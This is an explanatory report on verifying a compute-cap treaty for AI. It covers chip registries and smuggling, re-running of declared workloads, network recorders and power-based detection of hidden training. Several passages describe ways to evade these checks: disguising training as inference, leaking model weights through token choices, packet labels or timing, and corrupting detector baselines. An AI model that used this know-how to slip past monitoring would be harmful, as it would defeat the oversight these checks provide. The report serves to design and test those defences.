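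Investigators have to work from incomplete evidence. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but dollar values are a poor guide to the number of chips, and the method works only if at least one side records the trade honestly.

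US authorities secretly placed tracking devices in selected AI chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In December 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment that accuses a Chinese executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. It is an Nvidia customer, so a record of the first sale would not be enough to detect a later diversion.

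Smuggling aside, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know a chip's owner may still not know which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which covers only sites that public sources can confirm, accounts for 15 percent of the chips.

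The error under a future treaty could be smaller or larger than these gaps. Smugglers hide chips from the US government, and the Chinese government has had little reason to help find them. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to declare those chips, and it could search warehouses and company accounts that American investigators can't reach. But a government that wanted to cheat could hide its own chips far better than a smuggler can.

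### Location checks in law and in products

Smuggling has given the United States a reason to build part of this system without a treaty. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require verifying where exported chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

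By 9 December 2026, the House of Representatives had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was expected to vote within days (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool infers location from data about the servers and from communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 chips, or roughly 0.5 percent of the world's stock. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), when Nvidia first announced the tool in 2025, the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

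These measures would give engineers practical experience with location checks, including how often chips fail to reply even when their owners are following the rules. They would not be enough to verify a treaty, because they cover American exports but not chips inside the United States or chips made in China. A chip's location also reveals little about who controls it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A treaty would need records of who rents chips as well as who owns them.

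### When a complete count protects less

Even a perfect count would become less useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach that capability today but only 36 days by then, while drawing no more power than a large hotel. The computing that chips can do per watt also grows about 1.6 times a year, so the same computing power gradually fits into a less noticeable building.

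Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but then they would have to find smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals with caps ranging from 10^27 operations down to 10^24, the strictest of which would monitor any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. With a cap of 10^24, the 100 chips in a shipping container could exceed the cap in 290 days. Satellites would not pick out that container, so the verifier would depend on the registry and informants.

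Distributed training also weakens the count, because a large training run can be spread across several sites instead of housed in one large building. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little network traffic to detect. These models are small compared with the leading ones, and it is still unclear whether the method would work as well at that scale. A registry that tracks individual chips handles distributed training better than a search for big data centres does, which is Scher and Thiergart's main reason for preferring a registry.

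They also argue that large stocks of chips will continue to matter, because a better algorithm helps everyone and whoever has the most computing power can still train the most capable model. If governments mainly fear the most advanced system at any given time, they can concentrate on the biggest operators, but if they fear a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the number of chips needed to reach it keeps falling as algorithms improve.

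Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it, which can make a given level of ability available without a large training run. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. The two figures measure different abilities, and neither includes models that companies have not released.

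Someone who downloads such a model can typically fine-tune it with less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train it, according to research that Ansari cites. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is at most 10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could do in a month. Running the model takes far fewer chips.

The three-to-seven-month lag applies to a world without a cap. Companies that release open-weight models also need large clusters to train them, so a cap that covered those companies could prevent further releases, but it could not recall models already released. Governments would have to bring every capable developer under the cap within those few months to keep a newly discovered dangerous ability from becoming widely available.

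## Designs for checking declared work without exposing it

Even if a verifier had counted all of an operator's chips, it would still not know what they had been used for. The operator could prove this by handing over its code, training data and model weights, but it most wants to keep those from rivals. Researchers have therefore designed checks that process the records where neither side can copy them and release only the result. Nuclear information barriers work on the same principle, although AI inspectors would be checking a calculation that ended weeks ago instead of an object in front of them.

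### One check from start to finish

Suppose an operator declares that its 100,000 chips spent the year answering customers and training models below the cap of 10^26 operations. Harack and colleagues outline a confidential way to check this, and Baker and colleagues add details on how to re-run the work. Together they give six steps.

1. The operator keeps a record of its work in segments. A training segment runs from one saved copy of the model to the next, and an inference segment is a batch of requests and answers. Each contains the code, data, weights and settings that someone would need to repeat it.
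2. As it finishes each segment, the operator sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment, a short string that ties it to that exact record without revealing the contents.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random.
4. The operator delivers those segments to a sealed facility that both sides have inspected. Computers there check them against the earlier commitments.
5. The facility re-runs the segments and compares the results with those in the record. It can also test whether the work obeyed the rule, for instance by adding up the operations.
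6. The verifier learns whether everything matched. Nothing else leaves.

The commitment is usually a hash, a fixed-length value computed from the record with a public formula. One common formula, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, however long the record is. Changing a single character in the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash. The operator has to commit before it knows which segments the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could prepare a few hundred convincing segments and falsify the rest.

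Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the record, but a verifier could guess a short record and check whether its hash matches. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover any fluent passage of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. The operator can prevent this by hashing longer stretches of text together.

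### Honest runs that do not match

Ideally, the re-run would exactly match the original, but on AI chips it often doesn't, even when the operator is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

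The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. A different order can change how the result is rounded. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model that always picked the likeliest token produced 80 different outputs when given the same prompt 1,000 times.

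In their own method, the verifier feeds the operator's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, rather than generating a new one, and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position with the same random seed. This keeps one mismatch from throwing off everything after it. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The check also takes less computing time than generating a new answer, because a model can process a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one.

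Karvonen and colleagues could use 300 tokens of output to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a cheaper version with coarsely rounded weights. For one model, smaller deviations were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. The tests covered problems a customer might have with a supplier, such as wrong settings, software bugs and cheaper models, but not a government trying to pass off a training run as customer traffic.

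Engineers can also remove the differences at their source. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of the additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Three generations of Nvidia chips then gave identical bits in all seven test cases. Other parts of the model can still vary, and the experiments used single chips and fairly small models. Outputs also differed for a reason unrelated to hardware. One model's template inserted the current date into every prompt, so when tests ran past midnight, up to 38 percent of the prompts gave different outputs on different chips. A verifier would therefore need the exact inputs the operator used.

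A matching re-run shows that a record is consistent but does not quite prove that the operator did the work. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the model's weights with values the operator computed earlier and hid in the data, which a re-run would reproduce perfectly. The verifier could make this harder by requiring a random order for the training data, checking that each saved model has memorized its most recent training data best, and examining the structure of the code. But a fixed random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much of the training of reasoning models. Baker and colleagues accept that someone may invent attacks that these checks would miss.

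### How many segments to re-run

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier picks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 percent of segments are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (0.99^300 is about 0.05), the same chance as in the search for missing chips. If the year's work comes to 876,000 segments of 1,000 chip-hours each, re-running 300 of them takes about 0.03 percent of the original computation. A facility with 1,000 chips could finish in under two weeks.

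A forbidden run at the cap would use about 8 percent of the year's chip-hours. If the operator disguised all of it as customer traffic, 36 samples would give the verifier a 95 percent chance of picking part of it.

These figures assume that re-running a false segment always reveals it. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the 1 percent violator with 300 samples falls from 95 to 78 percent. Honest segments may also fail to match. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, a round of 300 has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. An agreement would therefore need to require a second test before any accusation, and exact repeatability would justify considerable engineering effort.

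None of these checks can detect work that the operator leaves out of the record. If the operator trains the forbidden model on 8 percent of its chip-hours and truthfully records the other 92 percent, no segment in the record is false. A check of 300 samples will then find that they all match, and taking more samples would not reveal the omission.

The verifier could look for undeclared work by comparing the declared operations with what the chips could have done in the time. But chips rarely run at full speed, and Baker and colleagues report that they can achieve anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of peak performance. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the operator has secretly reached 50, the declared work needs only 80 percent of the chip-hours the verifier expects, leaving 20 percent free, more than twice what the forbidden run requires. If an honest operator manages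 only 30 percent, a quarter of its chip-hours will look unexplained. Engineers are testing whether electrical measurements can narrow this uncertainty, as in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

### Recording everything that leaves the cluster

Cankaya and colleagues propose making hidden work useless instead of trying to see it. A secretly trained model is of little use while it stays inside the data centre, so they would put a recording device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The device would hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stored the data itself. The verifier could later pick any hash, and the operator would have to produce the matching data and show in a sealed facility that declared work generated it. An operator that had sent out the weights of an undeclared model would be unable to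 do this for the hashes of those weights.

Rival governments would struggle to agree on a processor that both trusted to do the hashing, so the design does not require one. Each side supplies some of the components and monitors the other's through passive splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in an optical fibre. This lets the operator confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier confirm that the operator's components have not altered them.

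An operator could also hide messages in the technical labels on each packet of data or in the timing between packets. At 1,000 connections a second, an operator who chose between two label values each time could send about 10 megabytes a day. The device therefore overwrites these labels with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To choose a random number, each side commits to a number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

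Storage would be affordable. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year if every token were sent in its own 200-byte wrapper. At early 2026 prices, hard drives to hold this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. Sensible packaging and compression could cut the volume by orders of magnitude.

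The largest remaining leak comes from the rounding differences. Because a re-run must allow a few mismatched tokens, the operator can hide a message in its choice of tokens, at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would close this channel.

Faking hardware failures would send out only about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too little to transmit a model, but in principle enough to report the yes-or-no results of hundreds of secret experiments. The device also can't stop a person from walking out with a drive, or a hidden transmitter from sending data by radio or over the power line, so the scheme depends on guards and physical inspection.

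Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, but the cluster in their storage estimate would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. Most of the parts already work at high speed elsewhere. For example, the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar network devices to time-stamp trades. The researchers expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

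Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder measure that needs no record of the work. Engineers would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The outside link could carry text but would be too slow for the updates that groups must exchange to train one large model together. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 4 bytes a token, one group would produce about 1 megabyte of text a second. Sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, would take 23 days over the same link. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut that to less than six hours. The limit would greatly slow secret training but might not stop it, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a cable.

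### Building hardware that both sides trust

Both the re-running scheme and the network recorder depend on the sealed facility, which would raise the same suspicions on each side as the sealed boxes for measuring warheads. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and run the computers, while the operator controls the room around them, searches people on their way out and blocks radio signals. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly build, maintain and secure a neutral data centre.

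Even with divided control, the two sides must still decide whose AI chips go inside. Re-running works best on the type of chip the operator used, so an American verifier might need Chinese chips to check a Chinese operator. Someone could have altered those chips during design or manufacture so that a secret signal makes them report a match. The verifier could imitate the chips in software on hardware it trusts, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, re-running 300 segments would take more than three times as many chip-hours as the operator's entire year of work.

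Inspectors can look for tampering by removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. A modern chip has up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample of chips. Harack and colleagues think it is infeasible to verify the whole structure of a leading chip after it has been made. They prefer to put the monitoring functions into separate, simpler devices, which the two sides could make together in an older type of factory.

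Chip makers already sell a partial substitute for the facility, called confidential computing. The chip uses encryption to hide data from the chip's owner while a program runs, then signs a statement identifying the program that produced the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this for confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, whereas leading training runs use thousands. An attacker with physical access may also be able to infer secrets from a chip's power use and timing.

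Such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in products of this kind from Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace both the trusted chips and the sealed building. Such a proof shows that a calculation came out as claimed without revealing what went into it. But producing the proofs is prohibitively slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about two months.

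*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter method in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in the calculation and the verifier tests only some of them. The weights stay secret, but the method assumes that both sides know the model's architecture, which leading developers often treat as a trade secret.

### Six layers of evidence

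Every method has a weakness, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six. They call each one a layer because they think a full version of it could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a log of the work they run | The verifier may not trust the maker, and flaws are hard to repair | On sale in limited forms |
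| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips or servers | Tapping individual chips requires redesigned hardware | Parts exist; the analysis is unsolved |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total chip use, and re-running checks the declared part | Large margins of error | Re-running software exists; the full system does not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent | In use in other fields |
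| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly | In use in other fields |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | In use |

The network taps in this scheme would sit inside the cluster, where they could observe hidden work directly, before its results leave. A tap on a server link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples of the data. Nobody yet knows how to show from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

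Layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each caught 60 percent of violations would together catch about 94 percent. But the taps and the sensors would both rely on trusted computers to analyse secret data, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. The three methods that depend on people complement the technical ones better. They could also expose attempts to sabotage the equipment, since secretly changing a chip's design would normally involve several levels of approval at the manufacturer.

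Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. To let them report safely, Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit a nearby building that the verifier secures. There, each employee could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say whether they were true. All visits would last the same length of time, so that anyone with something to report would not stand out. A determined state could still confine a violation to a small, loyal group, and that would become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

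Published treaty proposals also rely heavily on people. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, seven of eight proposals would use on-site inspectors to see what chips are doing, but only three would re-run declared work.

### Monitoring as a source of power

Equipment that lets a rival check a data centre could help the rival spy on it or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues would have both sides use identical devices with open designs and no internet connection, and let the operator take apart a random sample. They also consider AI chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. These would stop hidden clusters as well as detect them, but they bring back the problem of remote shutdown. The treaty could require several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the operator could issue its own licences while the verifier watched, so the verifier would still get most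 of the information but couldn't shut down the chips by withholding a licence.

The records also create a privacy risk at home. A year of everything an AI service sent its customers would reveal a great deal about their private lives and business. The foreign verifier would hold only hashes, but the operator's own government could demand the full text. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for as little as a few days, or letting large customers store their own. Short storage protects privacy but weakens the check, because a verifier who became suspicious in March could no longer examine the records from January.

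Their scheme covers only large-scale computing, which they see as a partial safeguard against government overreach, though better algorithms could make that limit harder to keep. They decline to recommend developing reliable lie detectors, which would make interviews far more effective but would also be useful to any police state.

### How soon the designs could work

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology. They think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, but that new features inside the chips would take several years. They concede that many questions remain open about the cost and difficulty of recording network traffic at scale.

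Eight months earlier, Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing for re-runs "a tall order". They estimated that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test one kind of secure processor that would sit beside existing AI chips. But they thought many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed them very soon.

The difference comes largely from their political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume governments will be willing to let inspectors enter data centres and perhaps read code, while Harack and colleagues want checks that would protect even military secrets. An early treaty would therefore need either unusual openness or an exemption for military computing, which would then go unchecked.

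Later work partly supports both reports. Software for re-running inference has advanced quickly, and Karvonen and colleagues have released theirs for anyone to use. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might install devices of the same class as the network recorder within months, but a year after their report the recorder had reached only a detailed design and a simulation.

Lack of funding is part of the reason. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure monitoring devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. The hard drives in Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case estimate for a single data centre would cost more than all of this funding.

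## Laboratory tests of detecting hidden AI training

An inspector can't find unrecorded work by re-running the work the operator did record, but the unrecorded work would still use electricity. In 2026, researchers tested whether an inspector could find hidden training by measuring a chip's power or current, or by reading its internal sensors.

Training and inference use a chip differently. In a training step, the model processes some text (the forward pass). The chip then calculates how each weight should change (the backward pass) and changes the weights (the update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it once. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, and the current it draws briefly drops. When many chips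 train one model, they stop about once a second to exchange results, so the whole cluster's power use falls and rises regularly.

### Detectors that learn what training looks like

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors that Nvidia chips already contain. They logged nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell training from other work. It classified 98.2 percent of the 30-second recordings correctly, and it wrongly flagged as training about 3 percent of those that contained none.

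The readings do not directly reveal a model's weights or data, but they reach the inspector through software that the operator controls. The method therefore depends on tamper-proof sensor readings, which do not yet exist. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where inspectors cannot trust the chip or the computer around it.

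An external probe avoids the problem of forged readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded training and inference on 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55 percent of the time. But someone has to install the probe inside the data centre and guard it.

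Both teams also disguised training as permitted work. Detection stayed high for most disguises but fell sharply for a few. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43 percent of the hardest kind when it had no examples of that kind to learn from. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught between 48 and 88 percent of their hardest kind. Adding a rule that checks for the drop in current during an update raised this to at least 98 percent, but they added it because this disguise had evaded the classifier. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

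Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of attack and defence, and in the last round the attacker knew exactly how the previous detector worked. The classifier caught a disguise every time once it had examples of it, but its detection rate for unfamiliar disguises ranged from 0% to 100%. A government trying to cheat would not supply examples, so the results for unfamiliar disguises are a better guide to how the classifier would perform in practice.

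### A detector that learns only permitted work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne tried the reverse approach, with a detector that learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. This suits an agreement that requires operators to declare every workload, because any undeclared work is then a violation.

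Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters. Processing prompts, generating answers and idling counted as permitted work. The detector scores each five-second stretch of current by how much it differs from permitted work. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of stretches exceed in separate recordings of permitted work. The monitor checks a new, overlapping stretch every second and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches are above the threshold.

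On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The recordings cut four short, and the monitor caught all the other 188. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, not counting 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the false alarm came during idle time. The monitor raised none during the 28 minutes of inference, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. The test day also included no separate recordings of prompt processing, which loads a chip differently from generating answers.

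An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Even harmless non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when it was undeclared. When Kimpson added a small amount of ordinary training to the recordings of permitted work, the detector stopped flagging other training of the same kind. A cap of 10^26 operations allows smaller training runs, so this monitor would probably be poor at distinguishing permitted runs from forbidden ones. It would be more useful at a site that has declared only inference.

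Kimpson also built two detectors using Gargiulo and Kulp's data and method and tried them on the new recordings. The one trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs of the disguise used in this comparison, but also flagged every recording of prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of the prompt-processing recordings, but missed one of the disguised runs completely. An inspector could not have predicted from the detectors themselves which of these mistakes each would make.

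### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor uses some of the recordings to train the detector on what permitted work looks like, and others to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either set is incomplete.

| Detector learned from | Threshold set with | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, prompts and idle time | Answers and idle time | Caught all 188 episodes | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
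| Answers only | Answers only | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Answers only | Answers and idle time | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |

Inspectors would quickly notice an alarm that hardly ever stopped, but they would have no such warning of the failure in the last row. That detector had never learned to recognize idle chips, so it gave idle time high scores. Raising the threshold enough to keep idle time from setting off the alarm also left hidden training undetected.

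An inspector can detect this fault by openly running some ordinary training on the chip and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the failed one flagged 0.17 percent.

But the same test can miss a corrupted reference. If an operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rises. Once training made up about 5 percent of those recordings, the monitor missed one disguised run completely, yet it still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training, which is so unlike permitted work that it stays above even the raised threshold. The test case has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training does, and inspectors may not know how close that is.

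Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions. In one check that used short references recorded on a single day, an average of 29 percent of the same kind of inference was flagged on other days.

### From one chip to 100,000

If each of a data centre's 100,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to check, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times.

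The figure is only illustrative because it rests on one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is statistically compatible with anything from about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. The measurement also comes from idle time, and a busy data centre could have a very different rate.

The verifier could reduce the number of false alarms that inspectors must respond to by pooling alarms across chips. A run that reaches 10^26 operations within a year needs about 8,000 of the 100,000 chips, so inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 chips would be in false alarm at any moment, and the count would almost never reach 100 by chance. A forbidden run would keep thousands of chips in alarm for months, provided the monitors could recognise it. A hidden run on fewer than 100 chips would need about 80 years or more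 to reach the cap.

This calculation assumes that false alarms on different chips are independent. In a real data centre they might not be, because a software update could change the current of all 100,000 chips within minutes.

Putting probes on a random sample of chips would also reduce false alarms. With 100 chips sampled, false alarms fall to about 11 an hour, and the chance that at least one of those chips belongs to an 8,000-chip run is still above 99.9 percent. This works only if the operator doesn't know which chips have probes, or if inspectors can move the probes without notice.

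### One meter for a whole building

A verifier could instead measure the whole building's power use and look for the rhythm of many chips training together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their detector uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It found undisguised training in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

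At that rate, each building would still produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings and raised an alarm only when the total was strong enough. This produced three false alarms over 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of training runs disguised this way within a day. Most of the others would have escaped detection no matter how long the test ran.

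In an experiment with a small model, that disguise increased the computing needed to train the model equally well by 93 percent. If the same were true of a run at the cap, the run would take about 15 percent of the year's chip-hours instead of 8 percent, which would make it harder to hide in the operator's accounts. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

Some workloads that don't train a model have a similar rhythm. The researchers simulated five kinds of these workloads, and a more elaborate version of their detector misclassified at least 97 percent of the recordings of each as training.

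Operators also have a legitimate reason to smooth the rhythm, because large power swings can destabilise the electricity grid. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes rack power supplies with batteries that spread sudden changes over 30 seconds or more. An inspector could place the meter between the batteries and the chips, but would then need access to the racks.

Real data centres are also less uniform than the simulation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with 83,000 chips, where engineers adjust their power limits while jobs are running. Electricity readings from the racks' power supplies were consistently too high, so the engineers corrected them using sensors further upstream in the power system. No one has yet tested the building-level detector under such conditions.

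### How much work a power meter can miss

The same three researchers got a much less encouraging result when they asked how much computation had taken place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that an older Nvidia chip, the A100, uses per operation. It varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the number format but also with the data, so the same amount of electricity can power very different numbers of operations.

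The researchers express possible hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. If inspectors know the total energy used and can confirm the format of the declared work, the theoretical upper limit on hidden work is 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In an actual test, they hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have.

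Re-running the declared work to measure its energy lowers the limit to 0.34, but only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which they currently have no practical way to check. If they don't know it, the limit stays at about 1. With further assumptions, including one about what kind of work the operator would hide, the limit falls to 0.059.

Even that would not be enough for the example used here. At full speed, 100,000 chips could do about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 operations would use only 3.2% of their capacity. If the A100 result held for the whole cluster, the remaining uncertainty would be large enough to hide almost two forbidden runs.

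The two papers are compatible because a rhythm in power use can reveal training without showing the size of the run. Power measurements therefore look more promising for a ban on training at a particular site than for a cap on operations, where inspectors also have to measure the size of each run.

### Electricity and undeclared sites

Power data might also help find undeclared chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100 chips with cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such a steady load; in one sample, only six of 796 larger buildings did.

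Parshall is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, who think a site with 10,000 chips has no distinctive power signature from outside, mostly because Parshall assumes access to detailed records from across the national grid. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has already used grid records to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It compared readings from power lines with customers' meters, and cut the thefts by more than 80 percent.

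The method would produce many false leads if that small sample were typical. About 490,000 American commercial buildings use at least 50 kilowatts on average, and at the sample's rate of six in 796, about 3,700 of them would be innocent buildings with a steady load. A national model of building energy use suggests there are only about eight such buildings. Chips that share a meter with a large factory would not stand out, and Parshall estimates that finding them could require tens of thousands of physical inspections a year. The calculation leaves out sites that generate their own power. It also concerns private groups hiding from their own government, but under a treaty the government holding the grid records might be the one cheating.

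### Larger systems and more capable opponents

The chip-level experiments were far smaller than the systems a treaty would cover. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips, perhaps because the chips have to exchange so much data. But nobody has tested these detectors on a full cluster training a leading model.

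The experiments also focused on ordinary training and fine-tuning, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this kind of training spends most of its time generating text instead of updating weights, so it may look more like inference to a detector.

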